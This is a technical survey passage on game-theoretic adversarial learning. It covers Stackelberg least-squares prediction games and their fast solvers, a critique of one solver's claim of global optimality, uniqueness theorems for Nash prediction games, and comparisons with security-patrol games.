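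$$F(q) = \min_w\;\lVert \alpha z + Xw - (1+\alpha)y\rVert^2 - q(1+\alpha)^2 .$$

The guess $q$ is too high if $F(q)$ is negative, because some weight vector then has a loss below $q$, and too low if $F(q)$ is positive. The search starts with the interval from 0 to $y^\top y$, which is the loss at $w = 0$, and halves it until it reaches a tolerance $\varepsilon$, which takes at most $\log_2(2y^\top y/\varepsilon)$ steps. In the one-feature example, the interval runs from 0 to 1. The first guess, 0.5, is too high, and the second, 0.25, gives $F = 0$.

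Computing $F(q)$ is itself a nonconvex problem, but treating $\alpha$ as a separate unknown makes it quadratic with a single quadratic constraint, $w^\top w = \gamma\alpha$. The S-lemma allows such problems to be rewritten as semidefinite programs. These are convex problems in which a symmetric matrix $M$ that depends on the unknowns must be positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^\top M v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. Standard solvers find their global optimum.

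The researchers tested the method on the records of 1,338 insurance customers, with simulated adversaries who wanted quotes either 100 or 300 dollars below their true costs. It had a lower mean squared error than the 2011 formulation and ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) at every $\gamma$ they tried. For the customers who wanted 300 dollars off, they reported an advantage over ridge regression of at least 120 dollars once $\gamma$ exceeded 0.5. The method also had a lower error than both alternatives at every $\gamma$ on a set of 1,599 red wines, whose simulated producers wanted higher quality ratings.

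In the insurance test, a customer who aims for exactly 300 dollars below the true cost has to know that cost, though real customers seldom know next year's medical costs so precisely. The manipulated data then reveal some of that information to the insurer. As the weights grow without limit, every prediction approaches $z$, so the insurer's error approaches 300 dollars for every customer, however uninformative the features are. This is probably why the plotted errors are so small, around a hundred dollars for the more modest group, although the bills range from 1,000 to 63,000 dollars.

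### From thirty programs to one

The search is slow. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that it required solving about 30 semidefinite programs for each problem. The theory also assumes that each program is solved exactly, which no numerical solver does.

They removed the search by making the guess one of the unknowns. Their single semidefinite program looks for the largest number $\mu$ that no weight vector can beat, together with a multiplier $\lambda$ that proves it. In the one-feature example the answer is $\mu = 1/4$ and $\lambda = 1$, and the proof is the identity

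$$(1+\alpha-w)^2 - \tfrac14(1+\alpha)^2 + (w^2-\alpha) = \tfrac12(2w-\alpha-1)^2 + \tfrac14(\alpha-1)^2 .$$

The right side is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. The last bracket on the left is zero for every real weight, because $\alpha = w^2$. Dividing the rest of the left side by $(1+\alpha)^2$ gives the learner's loss minus 1/4. The loss is therefore at least 1/4, and it equals 1/4 only at $w = 1$, where both squares are zero.

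A semidefinite program with thousands of features is still slow to solve, since each iteration takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. Wang and colleagues found a change of coordinates that makes the large matrix diagonal except for its last row and column. The condition on the matrix then splits into separate conditions on a few numbers each. This turns the problem into a second-order cone program, a simpler kind of convex problem, and each iteration takes only on the order of $n$ operations.

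With 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the original search took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program 178 seconds and the cone program 0.37 seconds. Wang and colleagues calculate that the cone program is more than 20,000 times faster than the search. Their calculation leaves out the change of coordinates, which requires all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix with $n+1$ rows and took another 0.41 seconds. With that included, the method is about 9,700 times faster. At 6,000 features, the change of coordinates took most of the time, around 11 seconds compared with about 3 for the cone program.

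### Least squares on a sphere

Some of the same researchers removed the eigenvalue computation a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, replace $w$ and $\alpha$ with

$$\tilde w = \frac{2}{\sqrt\gamma\,(1+\alpha)}\,w, \qquad \tilde\alpha = \frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}.$$

Since $w^\top w = \gamma\alpha$, the new variables satisfy

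$$\lVert\tilde w\rVert^2+\tilde\alpha^2 = \frac{4\alpha+(\alpha-1)^2}{(\alpha+1)^2} = 1,$$

so they always lie on a sphere of radius 1. Geometrically this is stereographic projection, the method mapmakers use to flatten a globe, run in reverse. The zero weight vector goes to the south pole, weight vectors with $\alpha = 1$ go to the equator, and ever larger weights approach the north pole. The way back is $w = \sqrt\gamma\,\tilde w/(1-\tilde\alpha)$.

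The prediction becomes $\tfrac12(1+\tilde\alpha)z + \tfrac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}X\tilde w$, with no fraction left that contains an unknown. The learner's problem is now

$$\min_{\tilde w,\,\tilde\alpha}\;\left\lVert \frac{\tilde\alpha}{2}z + \frac{\sqrt\gamma}{2}X\tilde w - \Big(y-\frac z2\Big)\right\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\tilde w\rVert^2+\tilde\alpha^2=1 .$$

For the one-feature example, the sphere is a circle and the objective is $(\tilde w/2 - 1)^2$. Its lowest value on the circle is 1/4, at $\tilde w = 1$ and $\tilde\alpha = 0$. Converting back gives $w = 1$, as before.

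The theorem behind this assumes that the original problem has a best weight vector, which it may not. For example, if $x = 0$ and $y = z = 1$, the adversary and the learner want the same prediction. The prediction is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, and the loss falls toward zero as the weights grow but never reaches it. On the sphere, the minimum is at the north pole, which does not correspond to any finite weight vector.

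Minimizing a quadratic function on a sphere is a well-studied problem. The 2022 paper uses a Krylov subspace method, which restricts the search to a small set of directions, solves the sphere problem there, and then adds another direction. The method uses the data matrix only to multiply vectors, so zero entries add no computation. If $N$ is the number of nonzero entries, a method of this type gets within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss in about $N/\sqrt\varepsilon$ operations, up to logarithmic factors. Outside one degenerate case, this improves to $N\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

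The gain is largest when most entries in the data are zero, as with word counts. With 15,000 examples, 30,000 features and one entry in 10,000 nonzero, the cone program took 991 seconds, including 912 seconds computing eigenvalues. The Krylov solver, called LTRSR, took 0.037 seconds. On data without zeros, it was 11 to 61 times as fast as the cone program. Wang and colleagues also tried a Newton-type method that moves over the surface of the sphere. It took 2.2 seconds on the sparse problem, but they note that it is not guaranteed to find the global minimum.

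In *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation* (2024), Li and Liu studied how close the weight vector computed for the same problem comes to a true vector that generated the labels. They assume that the features, the adversary's targets and the noise are all Gaussian, and that the number of features stays a fixed fraction of the number of examples as both grow. They report that the distance to the true vector then shrinks to zero. This is surprising because ordinary least squares does not achieve it even without an adversary. With half as many features as examples, and features of variance 1, the squared distance between the least-squares solution and the true vector stays near the variance of the noise.

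### The 2026 solver

*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* presents another way to solve the sphere problem. Collect the unknowns in one vector $r = (\tilde w, \tilde\alpha)$ and write the objective as $r^\top H r + 2g^\top r$ plus a constant. The matrix $H$ and the vector $g$ depend only on the data and $\gamma$. The solver uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps two copies of the solution. The copy $r$ may leave the sphere, the copy $s$ must stay on it, and a third vector $v$ accumulates the difference between them. Each round consists of three updates:

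$$r \leftarrow \Big(H+\frac\rho2 I\Big)^{-1}\Big(-g+\frac\rho2(s+v)\Big), \qquad s \leftarrow \frac{r-v}{\lVert r-v\rVert}, \qquad v \leftarrow v+s-r .$$

The number $\rho$ sets how strongly the method pulls the copies together. The matrix in the first update never changes, so the solver factorizes it once, using Cholesky decomposition, and every later round takes little computation. The factorization takes about $n^3/3$ operations for data without zeros, and far fewer when $H$ is mostly zeros.

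The table gives the paper's times in seconds for problems with 30,000 features and $\gamma = 0.1$.

| Examples | Share of nonzero entries | Cone program | LTRSR | ADMM with Cholesky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0.0001 | 342 | 1.35 | 0.68 |
| 90,000 | 0.0001 | 490 | 2.78 | 8.97 |
| 15,000 | 0.001 | 467 | 1.05 | 26.2 |
| 15,000 | 0.01 | 516 | 6.48 | 62.8 |

The new solver is faster than the cone program in every row of the table but faster than LTRSR only in the first. In the full set of sparse tests with this $\gamma$, it was faster than LTRSR in 15 of the 20 problems with the fewest nonzero entries and slower in all 40 other problems. The paper recommends it whenever there are at least as many features as examples, which doesn't fit these results.

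The first row is doubtful too. LTRSR took 1.35 seconds, but Wang and colleagues reported 0.037 seconds for a problem of the same size and sparsity. The cone program ran almost three times as fast on the newer computer, an Apple laptop, while LTRSR took 36 times as long. Perhaps the software was poorly suited to that machine, or the two teams used different stopping rules. If LTRSR matched its 2022 time, it would be about 18 times as fast as the new solver even in this row.

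### When a stationary point is the global optimum

The 2026 paper claims global optimality in its title. It argues that ADMM converges to a stationary point of the loss on the sphere, and that every stationary point of a quadratic function on a sphere is a global optimum.

The second step is wrong. If the quadratic term is zero, the objective is $2g^\top r$, which is lowest at $r = -g/\lVert g\rVert$ and highest at the opposite point on the sphere. Both points are stationary. The game can't produce this case, since $H = 0$ forces $g = 0$, but the one-feature example has the same problem. On its circle, $\tilde w = 1$ and $\tilde w = -1$ are both stationary. The loss is 1/4 at the first point and 9/4, the highest possible, at the second, which corresponds to $w = -1$.

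A stationary point satisfies $(H+\lambda I)r = -g$ for some number $\lambda$. To be a global minimum it must also make $H+\lambda I$ positive semidefinite, a condition that Wang and colleagues listed in 2022. For any other point $r'$ on the sphere, the difference in loss is

$$(r'-r)^\top(H+\lambda I)(r'-r),$$

which is never negative when the condition holds. In the one-feature example $H$ has the eigenvalues 1/4 and 0. At $\tilde w = 1$ the multiplier is $\lambda = 1/4$, so $H+\lambda I$ has the eigenvalues 1/2 and 1/4 and the point passes. At $\tilde w = -1$ the multiplier is $-3/4$, both eigenvalues are negative, and the point fails.

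The paper's proof mishandles the multiplier. It minimizes an auxiliary function by setting the gradient to zero, and it allows the multiplier to have either sign. When the multiplier is negative, the function has no minimum, so a point where the gradient is zero is not a minimizer.

An algorithm that moves downhill is unlikely to end at a maximum, but it can end at a poor local minimum. This can happen with $\gamma = 1$ and two examples that have one feature each. The first has $x = 2$, $y = 1$ and $z = 0$, and the second has $x = 0$, $y = 2$ and $z = 4$. At $w = 1$ both manipulated predictions are correct, so the loss is 0. At $w = -1$ the loss is 4, and every small change in $w$ increases it. If the ADMM updates start at $w = -1$ with $\rho = 10$ and $v = 0$, the first coordinate of $r$ moves to $-0.667$, $-0.944$ and $-0.991$ before settling at $-1$. Nearby starting points lead there too.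 The paper suggests a sufficiently large $\rho$ to ensure convergence, but that doesn't prevent this outcome, because the updates can stay at $w = -1$ for every $\rho$ above 4.

In the paper's experiments on real data, the solver's losses agreed with those of the cone program to within one part in 10,000, so the solver found the global optimum in those tests. A user can also check any answer by computing $\lambda = -r^\top(Hr+g)$ and adding it to the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. If the sum is not negative, the answer is globally optimal. For very large problems, that eigenvalue may take a long time to compute.

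### What linear predictors and squared losses leave out

A squared loss penalizes a miss in either direction. A customer who wants a quote of 4,700 dollars and would get 4,500 by reporting honestly therefore misreports to pay 200 dollars more, while a real customer would accept the lower quote. The logistic adversary of the 2011 game behaves more sensibly here, but it does not produce the weighted average that all these solvers depend on.

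The learner has a similar problem if it uses the game for classification. If spam is labeled 1 and legitimate mail $-1$, the squared loss on a spam message is 4 whether its score is 3 or $-1$, although the filter would correctly block the message with a score of 3.

The adversary can still make fractional changes to yes-or-no features, so in the insurance test it could move the smoker feature 40 percent of the way from no to yes. Bishop and colleagues name the squared-distance cost as a limitation and leave other costs to future work. They also acknowledge that the learner needs to know $z$ for every training example, although it often cannot know what data providers want.

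The assumption of a linear predictor is harder to relax. The derivation relies on the prediction changing at a constant rate as the adversary moves the data, and a neural network's prediction does not. A kernel can make the predictor nonlinear in the original data, but Bishop and colleagues can then guarantee only the best predictor that is a combination of the training examples. As in the 2011 game, a predictor outside that set may be better, because any extra weight also changes the adversary's response.

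Even with the usual penalty on large weights, the fast solvers do not apply as they stand, because on the sphere the penalty becomes a multiple of $(1+\tilde\alpha)/(1-\tilde\alpha)$ and the objective is no longer quadratic. In the NeurIPS 2020 reviews of *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, one reviewer called the model natural but narrow in potential application, and another doubted that the analysis would extend directly beyond linear regression. Later papers have made the solution much faster to compute, but they keep the same linear predictor, squared losses and known targets.

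## When committing first differs from moving simultaneously

In the spam game of 2011 and in the least-squares games, the learner commits to a model before the adversary acts. Brückner and colleagues kept the costs of the spam game in 2012 but had the learner and the senders move at the same time. The learner picks a filter $w$, the senders pick a rewritten collection of messages $D$, and neither sees the other's choice. A Nash equilibrium is then a pair $(w^N, D^N)$ with

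$$L(w^N, D^N) = \min_w L(w, D^N), \qquad A(w^N, D^N) = \min_D A(w^N, D).$$

In the first equation, the learner treats the senders' messages as fixed, but a learner who moves first knows that the messages will depend on $w$.

Brückner and colleagues think it is reasonable to play a Nash equilibrium only under four assumptions: both players act simultaneously, both know both cost functions and all available actions, both minimize their own cost, and the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. They include the last assumption because two players who aim at different equilibria can end up with a combination of actions that is arbitrarily bad for either player.

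The first assumption fails when senders can test the filter, and Brückner and colleagues accept that a Stackelberg game suits such cases better. They recommend playing the simultaneous game repeatedly when the learner can add each new attack to the training data and update the model.

The second assumption is a strong one. A spammer who sees the filter can respond to it without knowing what the mail provider wants, but one who can't see it has to work out the provider's choice from the provider's costs. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) make the same point about attackers and security patrols in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. They think assuming this knowledge is much harder to justify in practice, and suggest that this may be one reason the patrol-planning software used at Los Angeles airport relies on a Stackelberg model.

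### When an equilibrium exists

A simultaneous prediction game has at least one Nash equilibrium under three conditions. Both players' losses must be convex in the score and have two continuous derivatives. The penalties on large weights and on changes to the data must be strongly convex, meaning they curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Each player must choose from a set that is convex, closed and bounded.

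Each player then has exactly one best response to each action of the other, and this response changes continuously with that action. The map from a pair $(w, D)$ to the pair of best responses is therefore continuous. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from such a set into itself has at least one fixed point. At a fixed point, each action is a best response to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

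The one-feature example from the least-squares game shows what can happen without a penalty on $w$. The true feature is 1, the true label is 1, the adversary wants a prediction of 0, and $\gamma = 1$. The adversary's best response to $w$ is $\hat x = 1/(1+w^2)$, and the learner's best response to $\hat x$ is $w = 1/\hat x$. An equilibrium would need

$$w = 1 + w^2,$$

which no real number satisfies, because $w^2 - w + 1 = (w-\tfrac12)^2 + \tfrac34$ is always positive.

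Suppose the learner keeps retraining on the latest manipulated data. The first fit, to honest data, gives $w = 1$. The adversary halves the feature, so the learner doubles the weight to 2. The adversary then cuts the feature to 1/5, and the learner raises the weight to 5, then to 26, then to 677. Each new model fits its training data perfectly, but the squared error after the adversary responds keeps growing: 0.25 at $w = 1$, 0.36 at $w = 2$, 0.65 at $w = 5$ and 0.92 at $w = 26$.

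A bound on the weight would restore an equilibrium, though not a very informative one. If $w$ cannot exceed 5, then $w = 5$ is an equilibrium choice only because the learner would prefer 26 but can't choose it. With a bound of 26, the equilibrium is at 26 and the error is higher. In their experiments, Brückner and colleagues bound both players' actions by an arbitrarily large constant, so in practice the penalties have to keep the equilibrium at a sensible size.

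### The flaw in the 2009 theorem

To show that there is only one equilibrium, Brückner and colleagues use a criterion that the mathematician J. B. Rosen published in 1965. Let $G$ be the vector that stacks the gradient of the learner's cost with respect to $w$ on top of the gradient of the adversary's cost with respect to the data. If $p$ and $q$ are two different equilibria, neither player can lower its cost by moving from $p$ toward $q$, so $G(p)^\top(q-p) \ge 0$. For the same reason $G(q)^\top(p-q) \ge 0$. Adding these gives

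$$\big(G(p)-G(q)\big)^\top(p-q) \le 0 .$$

A game therefore has at most one equilibrium if this expression is positive for every two different pairs of actions. The expression is positive if the matrix $J$ of derivatives of $G$ is positive definite, meaning that $v^\top J v > 0$ for every nonzero vector $v$. The same argument works if each player's gradient is first multiplied by a fixed positive number.

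Brückner and Scheffer had published a uniqueness theorem in 2009. Their proof split $J$ into two matrices, showed that every eigenvalue of each has a positive real part, and concluded that the same holds for the sum. In 2010 Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at Würzburg, noticed that this doesn't follow. A small example shows why:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\3&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

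Both matrices on the left have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues 5 and −1. Even positive eigenvalues would not guarantee that $v^\top J v > 0$ for every nonzero $v$, because $J$ is generally not symmetric. For example, if $J$ is the first matrix above and $v = (1,-1)$, then $v^\top J v = -1$.

Kanzow joined the other two for the 2012 paper, which explains the error and proves a different theorem. The old theorem was that the game has a unique equilibrium if one player's loss rises with the prediction and the other's falls. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019) still present it as proved in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*.

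The 2012 theorem adds two main requirements to the conditions for existence. The two losses must have the same second derivative at every score, and the penalties must be large enough. With the squared penalties of the spam game, the second requirement is

$$\lambda\gamma > n\,\tau^2\sum_{i=1}^n c_i a_i ,$$

where $\tau$ is the largest value that $\tfrac12\lvert \ell_L' + \ell_A'\rvert$ can take. A third requirement, on how the transformation cost combines different messages, holds automatically for squared distances.

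Only the product of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ matters, so a heavy penalty on one player can make up for a light one on the other. Roughly, a large $\lambda$ limits how strongly the learner reacts to changed data, and a large $\gamma$ limits how strongly the adversary reacts to a changed model. The requirement of equal second derivatives is more restrictive. It excludes games between a learner with logistic loss and an adversary who simply wants low scores, because the adversary's loss is then linear and its second derivative is zero.

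### Nash logistic regression

Nash logistic regression is the version of the simultaneous game in which both players have logistic losses. The learner's loss is $\log(1+e^{-yz})$ for a message with score $z$ and label $y$. All senders have the loss $\log(1+e^{z})$, as in the 2011 game with senders who want delivery. Both losses have the second derivative

$$\frac{1}{(1+e^{z})(1+e^{-z})},$$

whatever the label, and $\tau$ is below 1. If all messages count equally, the game has exactly one equilibrium whenever $\lambda\gamma \ge 1$. With $\gamma = 8$, for example, the learner needs a $\lambda$ of at least 0.125.

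The theorem does not apply directly to a support vector machine, because the hinge loss has no derivative at its corner. Brückner and colleagues replace the corner with a piece of a cosine curve and call the result the Nash support vector machine. For this version, the theorem's condition is $\lambda\gamma > 1$.

They offer two ways to compute the equilibrium. One uses the Nikaido–Isoda function, which adds up how much each player could reduce its loss by changing its own action while the other's action stays fixed. This total is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. At each step, the solver computes both players' best responses to the current pair of actions and moves the pair part of the way toward them, choosing the step length so that the total falls.

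The other is an extragradient method. If both players just step down their own gradients, they can circle the equilibrium without reaching it. The extragradient solver therefore takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them for the real step from the original position.

The first solver usually needs only a few steps, but each one involves several optimization problems, and training can take up to 150 times as long as for an ordinary classifier. The extragradient method has much simpler steps but often needs several thousand of them. The timings did not show which is faster overall.

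Brückner and colleagues also tested penalties too small for the theorem. They repeatedly drew 400 emails and started the two solvers from different random points. When $\lambda\gamma$ was 1 or more, the solvers always reached the same solution to within numerical accuracy. They still did when the product was too small by a factor of up to 4. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or started to converge to different equilibria. (The text puts these violations at factors of 8 and 16, but the plot's legend gives 16 and 64.) So the condition is stricter than necessary on this data, though not by a huge margin.

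### Why the leader never does worse

Suppose that the adversary has exactly one best response $B(w)$ to each model, as in the reformulated spam game. Let $(w^N, D^N)$ be any Nash equilibrium. Since $D^N$ is a best response to $w^N$, it must be $B(w^N)$. A learner who moves first could commit to $w^N$ and would then have the same cost as in the Nash equilibrium. Its best commitment can only be as good or better:

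$$\min_w L\big(w, B(w)\big) \;\le\; L\big(w^N, B(w^N)\big) = L(w^N, D^N).$$

The proof requires the adversary's best response to be unique, but it doesn't require convexity. If the adversary had several best responses, it could answer $w^N$ with one that hurts the learner more.

In a more general result from game theory, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) studied games with finitely many actions in which the leader commits to random choices with fixed probabilities. They showed in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, usually a single number, and as a set are at least as good as the leader's payoffs in the simultaneous game. The comparison also holds if the simultaneous game allows correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation. The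 journal version, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010), starts from games in which each player chooses from a convex set.

To see when the leader does strictly better, differentiate its cost with respect to the model:

$$\frac{d}{dw}L\big(w,B(w)\big) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial D}\,\frac{dB}{dw}.$$

The last part is the interaction term, which measures how the attack changes when the model changes. At a Nash equilibrium away from the edge of the permitted range, $\partial L/\partial w$ is zero. If the interaction term isn't zero, the learner can lower its loss with a small change to the model, provided it can commit to that change.

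None of this determines whether the adversary gains or loses when the learner commits first. In the filter game, the learner's commitment raised the spammer's loss from 7 to 9, but the next example has a different outcome.

### The one-feature example with a penalty

Add a penalty of $0.1w^2$ to the learner's cost in the one-feature example, so that it becomes

$$(w\hat x - 1)^2 + 0.1w^2 .$$

The adversary's best response is still $\hat x = 1/(1+w^2)$. The learner's best response to a fixed $\hat x$ is now

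$$w = \frac{\hat x}{\hat x^2+0.1},$$

which is at most about 1.58 however small the feature becomes. Substituting the first formula into the second gives the equation for a Nash equilibrium:

$$0.1w^5 + 0.2w^3 - w^2 + 1.1w - 1 = 0 .$$

The left side increases with $w$ when $w$ is positive and is negative otherwise, so the equation has exactly one solution, $w \approx 1.574$. The adversary reduces the feature to 0.288, which makes the prediction 0.453. The learner's squared error is 0.300 and its penalty is 0.248, for a total cost of 0.547.

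A learner who moves first instead minimizes

$$\left(\frac{w}{1+w^2} - 1\right)^2 + 0.1w^2 .$$

The minimum is at $w \approx 0.780$. The adversary leaves the feature at 0.622, the prediction is 0.485, and the cost is $0.265 + 0.061 = 0.326$. Committing first lowers the learner's cost by about 40 percent. Most of the reduction comes from the smaller penalty, but the prediction is also closer to the true label, even though the weight is half as large.

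This happens because the simultaneous learner treats the feature value of 0.288 as fixed. It then needs a large weight to get the prediction anywhere near 1, and lowering the weight would make the prediction worse. But the feature is that small because the adversary is reacting to the large weight. Once this reaction is included, raising the weight above 1 both lowers the prediction and increases the penalty. At the Nash equilibrium the interaction term is about 0.45, so a learner who could commit to a weight 0.01 lower would reduce its loss by roughly 0.0045.

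The learner's commitment has to be binding. In the filter game, once the adversary has set the feature to 0.622, the learner would want to raise the weight from 0.78 to 1.28, which would lower its cost to 0.206. The Nikaido–Isoda function therefore equals 0.12 at the Stackelberg solution, all of it from this possible reduction in the learner's cost. An adversary who expected the learner to raise the weight would reduce the feature further.

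A learner who retrains after every attack makes this switch each time. Starting from honest data, its weight goes from 0.909 to 1.370 to 1.574, where it stays. Its cost after the adversary's response rises from 0.335 to 0.462 to 0.547. Unlike in the version without a penalty, retraining converges, but it converges to the Nash equilibrium, and the learner would have done better to keep its first model. That model ignores the adversary, yet its cost is only 0.009 higher than that of the best commitment. This is partly luck, since the ordinary fit has a weight close to the best one in this example.

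The example also shows that the 2012 uniqueness condition is sufficient but not necessary. With the factors of one half that Brückner and colleagues put in their penalties, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 2$, so $\lambda\gamma = 0.4$. The theorem requires this product to exceed $\tau^2$, which is at least 1 if the learner may choose $w = 0$, but the example still has only one equilibrium.

### Zero-sum games

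Moving first brings no advantage in a zero-sum game that has a Nash equilibrium. Let the adversary's cost be $-L$, and let $v = L(w^N, D^N)$ be the learner's cost in the equilibrium. The adversary cannot raise this cost by changing the data alone, so a learner who commits to $w^N$ pays at most $v$. If the learner commits to any other $w$, the adversary can still choose $D^N$. The learner's cost is then at least $v$, because $w^N$ was its best response to $D^N$. Together these give

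$$\min_w\max_D L(w,D) = v = \max_D\min_w L(w,D),$$

where the second equality follows from the same argument with the adversary moving first. The converse also holds. If the two outer expressions are equal and both players have actions that attain them, then any such pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium. The learner's Stackelberg choices and its Nash choices are then exactly the same.

The two expressions can differ if the players cannot randomize. Suppose the learner's cost is $(w\hat x-1)^2$ and the adversary, who wants to maximize it, can choose any $\hat x$ between 0.5 and 1.5. If the learner moves first, its best choice is $w = 1$, which gives a cost of 0.25. If the adversary moves first, the learner sets $w = 1/\hat x$ and has a cost of 0. Each player does worse by going first, and the game has no Nash equilibrium in fixed actions.

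If the adversary can randomize, it can choose 0.5 with probability 3/4 and 1.5 with probability 1/4. The learner's best response is then $w = 1$, with an average loss of 0.25, so the order of moves no longer matters. Adversarial training of neural networks also solves a min-max problem. A network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the order of moves may matter there too.

### Security patrols

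In some games that are not zero-sum, the leader's best commitment is also a Nash strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues studied security games, in which a defender spreads patrols over several targets and an attacker chooses one of them. Guarding the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the two may value the targets quite differently.

Suppose one patrol can guard either a museum or a depot, and an attack succeeds only at the unguarded building. A successful attack on the museum gives the attacker 4, and the defender loses 10. At the depot, the attacker gains 2 and the defender loses 1. If the patrol guards the museum two thirds of the time, the attacker expects 4/3 at either building. This split is both the defender's Nash equilibrium strategy and its best commitment, and it depends only on the attacker's payoffs, 4 and 2.

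Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this is true in general. The defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's maximum expected payoff, as in a zero-sum game. It follows that Nash equilibria are interchangeable, so the defender can take its strategy from one and the attacker from another, and the result is still an equilibrium. The fourth assumption of the simultaneous prediction game, that only one equilibrium exists, is therefore unnecessary here.

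The same strategy can still lead to different losses. In the simultaneous game, the attacker goes to the museum with probability 1/11, which leaves the defender indifferent about where to patrol, and the defender expects to lose 0.91. When the defender commits first, it can make the depot very slightly more attractive to the attacker, and its expected loss is close to 0.67.

For the leader's strategy to be a Nash strategy, a patrol that can cover a set of targets must also be able to cover any part of that set. Checks on single airport terminals meet this condition, but air marshals' schedules don't, because marshals have to fly complete round trips. In principle a marshal could meet it by travelling one leg as an ordinary passenger, but attackers would have to believe that the marshal would not step in during a hijacking.

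Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which committing first changes the outcome. A patrol can guard either targets 1 and 2 together or two other targets that hardly interest the attacker. Attacking target 1 gives the attacker 5 if it is unguarded and 2 if it is guarded, while attacking target 2 gives 4 if unguarded and 3 if guarded. The defender gets 9 or 10 from an attack on target 1, but −3 or −2 from an attack on target 2, with the higher payoff in each case when the target is guarded. If the defender commits to guarding targets 1 and 2 half the time, the attacker is indifferent between them and is assumed to choose target 1, so the defender gets 9.5. In the simultaneous game, the defender has no reason to send the patrol elsewhere and always guards targets 1 and 2. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2.

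The learner in the penalized one-feature example is in much the same position. Its best commitment looks too weak once the opponent has moved, but that weakness leads the opponent to respond in a way that is better for the learner. Korzhyk and colleagues found that such conflicts were very rare in randomly generated patrol games without flexible schedules, but fairly common when the attacker could strike several targets at once. Prediction games have no comparable guarantee that the two strategies will agree.

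### When the adversary moves first

Some researchers reverse the order and have the learner respond to the adversary. In *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010), the adversary chooses how to transform the bad items, and the data miner then sees the transformation and tunes the classifier.

Brückner and Scheffer object that the learner then only has to solve an ordinary fitting problem. In the one-feature example without a penalty, the learner can set $w = 1/\hat x$ to undo any change except deletion of the feature.

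It doesn't follow that the learner is better off this way. With the penalty of $0.1w^2$, an adversary who moves first minimizes

$$\left(\frac{\hat x^2}{\hat x^2+0.1}\right)^2 + (\hat x-1)^2$$

and cuts the feature to 0.258. The learner's fitting problem is then easy, but it has to fit badly damaged data. The table compares the three orders of play.

| Who moves first | Weight $w$ | Changed feature $\hat x$ | Prediction | Learner's cost | Adversary's cost |
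|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.326 | 0.378 |
| Neither | 1.57 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.547 | 0.712 |
| Adversary | 1.55 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.601 | 0.710 |

Moving first helps the adversary slightly compared with moving simultaneously, as the inequality for leaders implies. But both players do best by far when the learner moves first, because the small weight gives the adversary less reason to manipulate the data and the learner gets better data.

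Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues instead use their game to find out whether a classifier will still be useful after both sides have adapted. For example, a detector might flag computers that send too many emails. Malware can avoid it by sending fewer, but sending almost none would earn nothing. The detector's operator can't keep lowering the threshold, because this would flag too many legitimate computers. The email volume and threshold they settle on determine whether the number of emails is a useful attribute to monitor.

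They search for this equilibrium with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck, and compare sets of attributes by how well a classifier performs there. In their simulations, attributes that worked well at first did not always work well in the long term. The game can also help a lender decide which claims to verify. A loan applicant can easily lie about owning a home until the lender starts checking, and the lender can rerun the model with a higher cost for that lie to see what checking would achieve.

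This answers part of the objection. The learner chooses the attributes before the adversary moves, which Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues say gives the learner the advantage. In effect, the learner leads when choosing attributes and follows when choosing parameters. Brückner and Scheffer are still right that choosing parameters is an ordinary fitting problem, so the model offers little help to someone who already has the attributes and wants to know which filter to install.

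Liu and Chawla (2010), in *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization*, also study a Stackelberg game, with convex losses, and report that their classifier is more robust when the data are manipulated again. Zhou and colleagues list this game among those the adversary leads, and note that it requires knowing only the adversary's payoff function.

Chivukula, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries*, apply the same order to neural networks that classify images. The adversary manipulates the data and the network retrains on it, and they repeat this until the adversary's payoff stops rising. They acknowledge that retraining is a weak defense in practice, because attackers can produce new evasions faster and with less effort than a classifier can learn from them. If so, the adversary will often have moved again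 even when the learner plans to move last.

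## Adversaries with more than one best response

The proof that a learner loses nothing by moving first assumed that the adversary has exactly one best response to each model. This assumption fails in the filter game if rewriting adds 2 to the spammer's loss instead of 3. The losses are then as follows, again with the learner's first.

| | Spammer sends plain | Spammer rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | 2, 8 | 6, 6 |
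| Strict filter | 5, 9 | 7, 9 |

Both actions cost the spammer 9 against the strict filter, so both are best responses. The learner loses 5 if the spammer sends plain messages and 7 if the spammer rewrites them, but the spammer's costs don't determine which it will do. *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026) calls a bilevel problem with such ties not well-posed, because the leader's cost is ambiguous without a tie-breaking rule.

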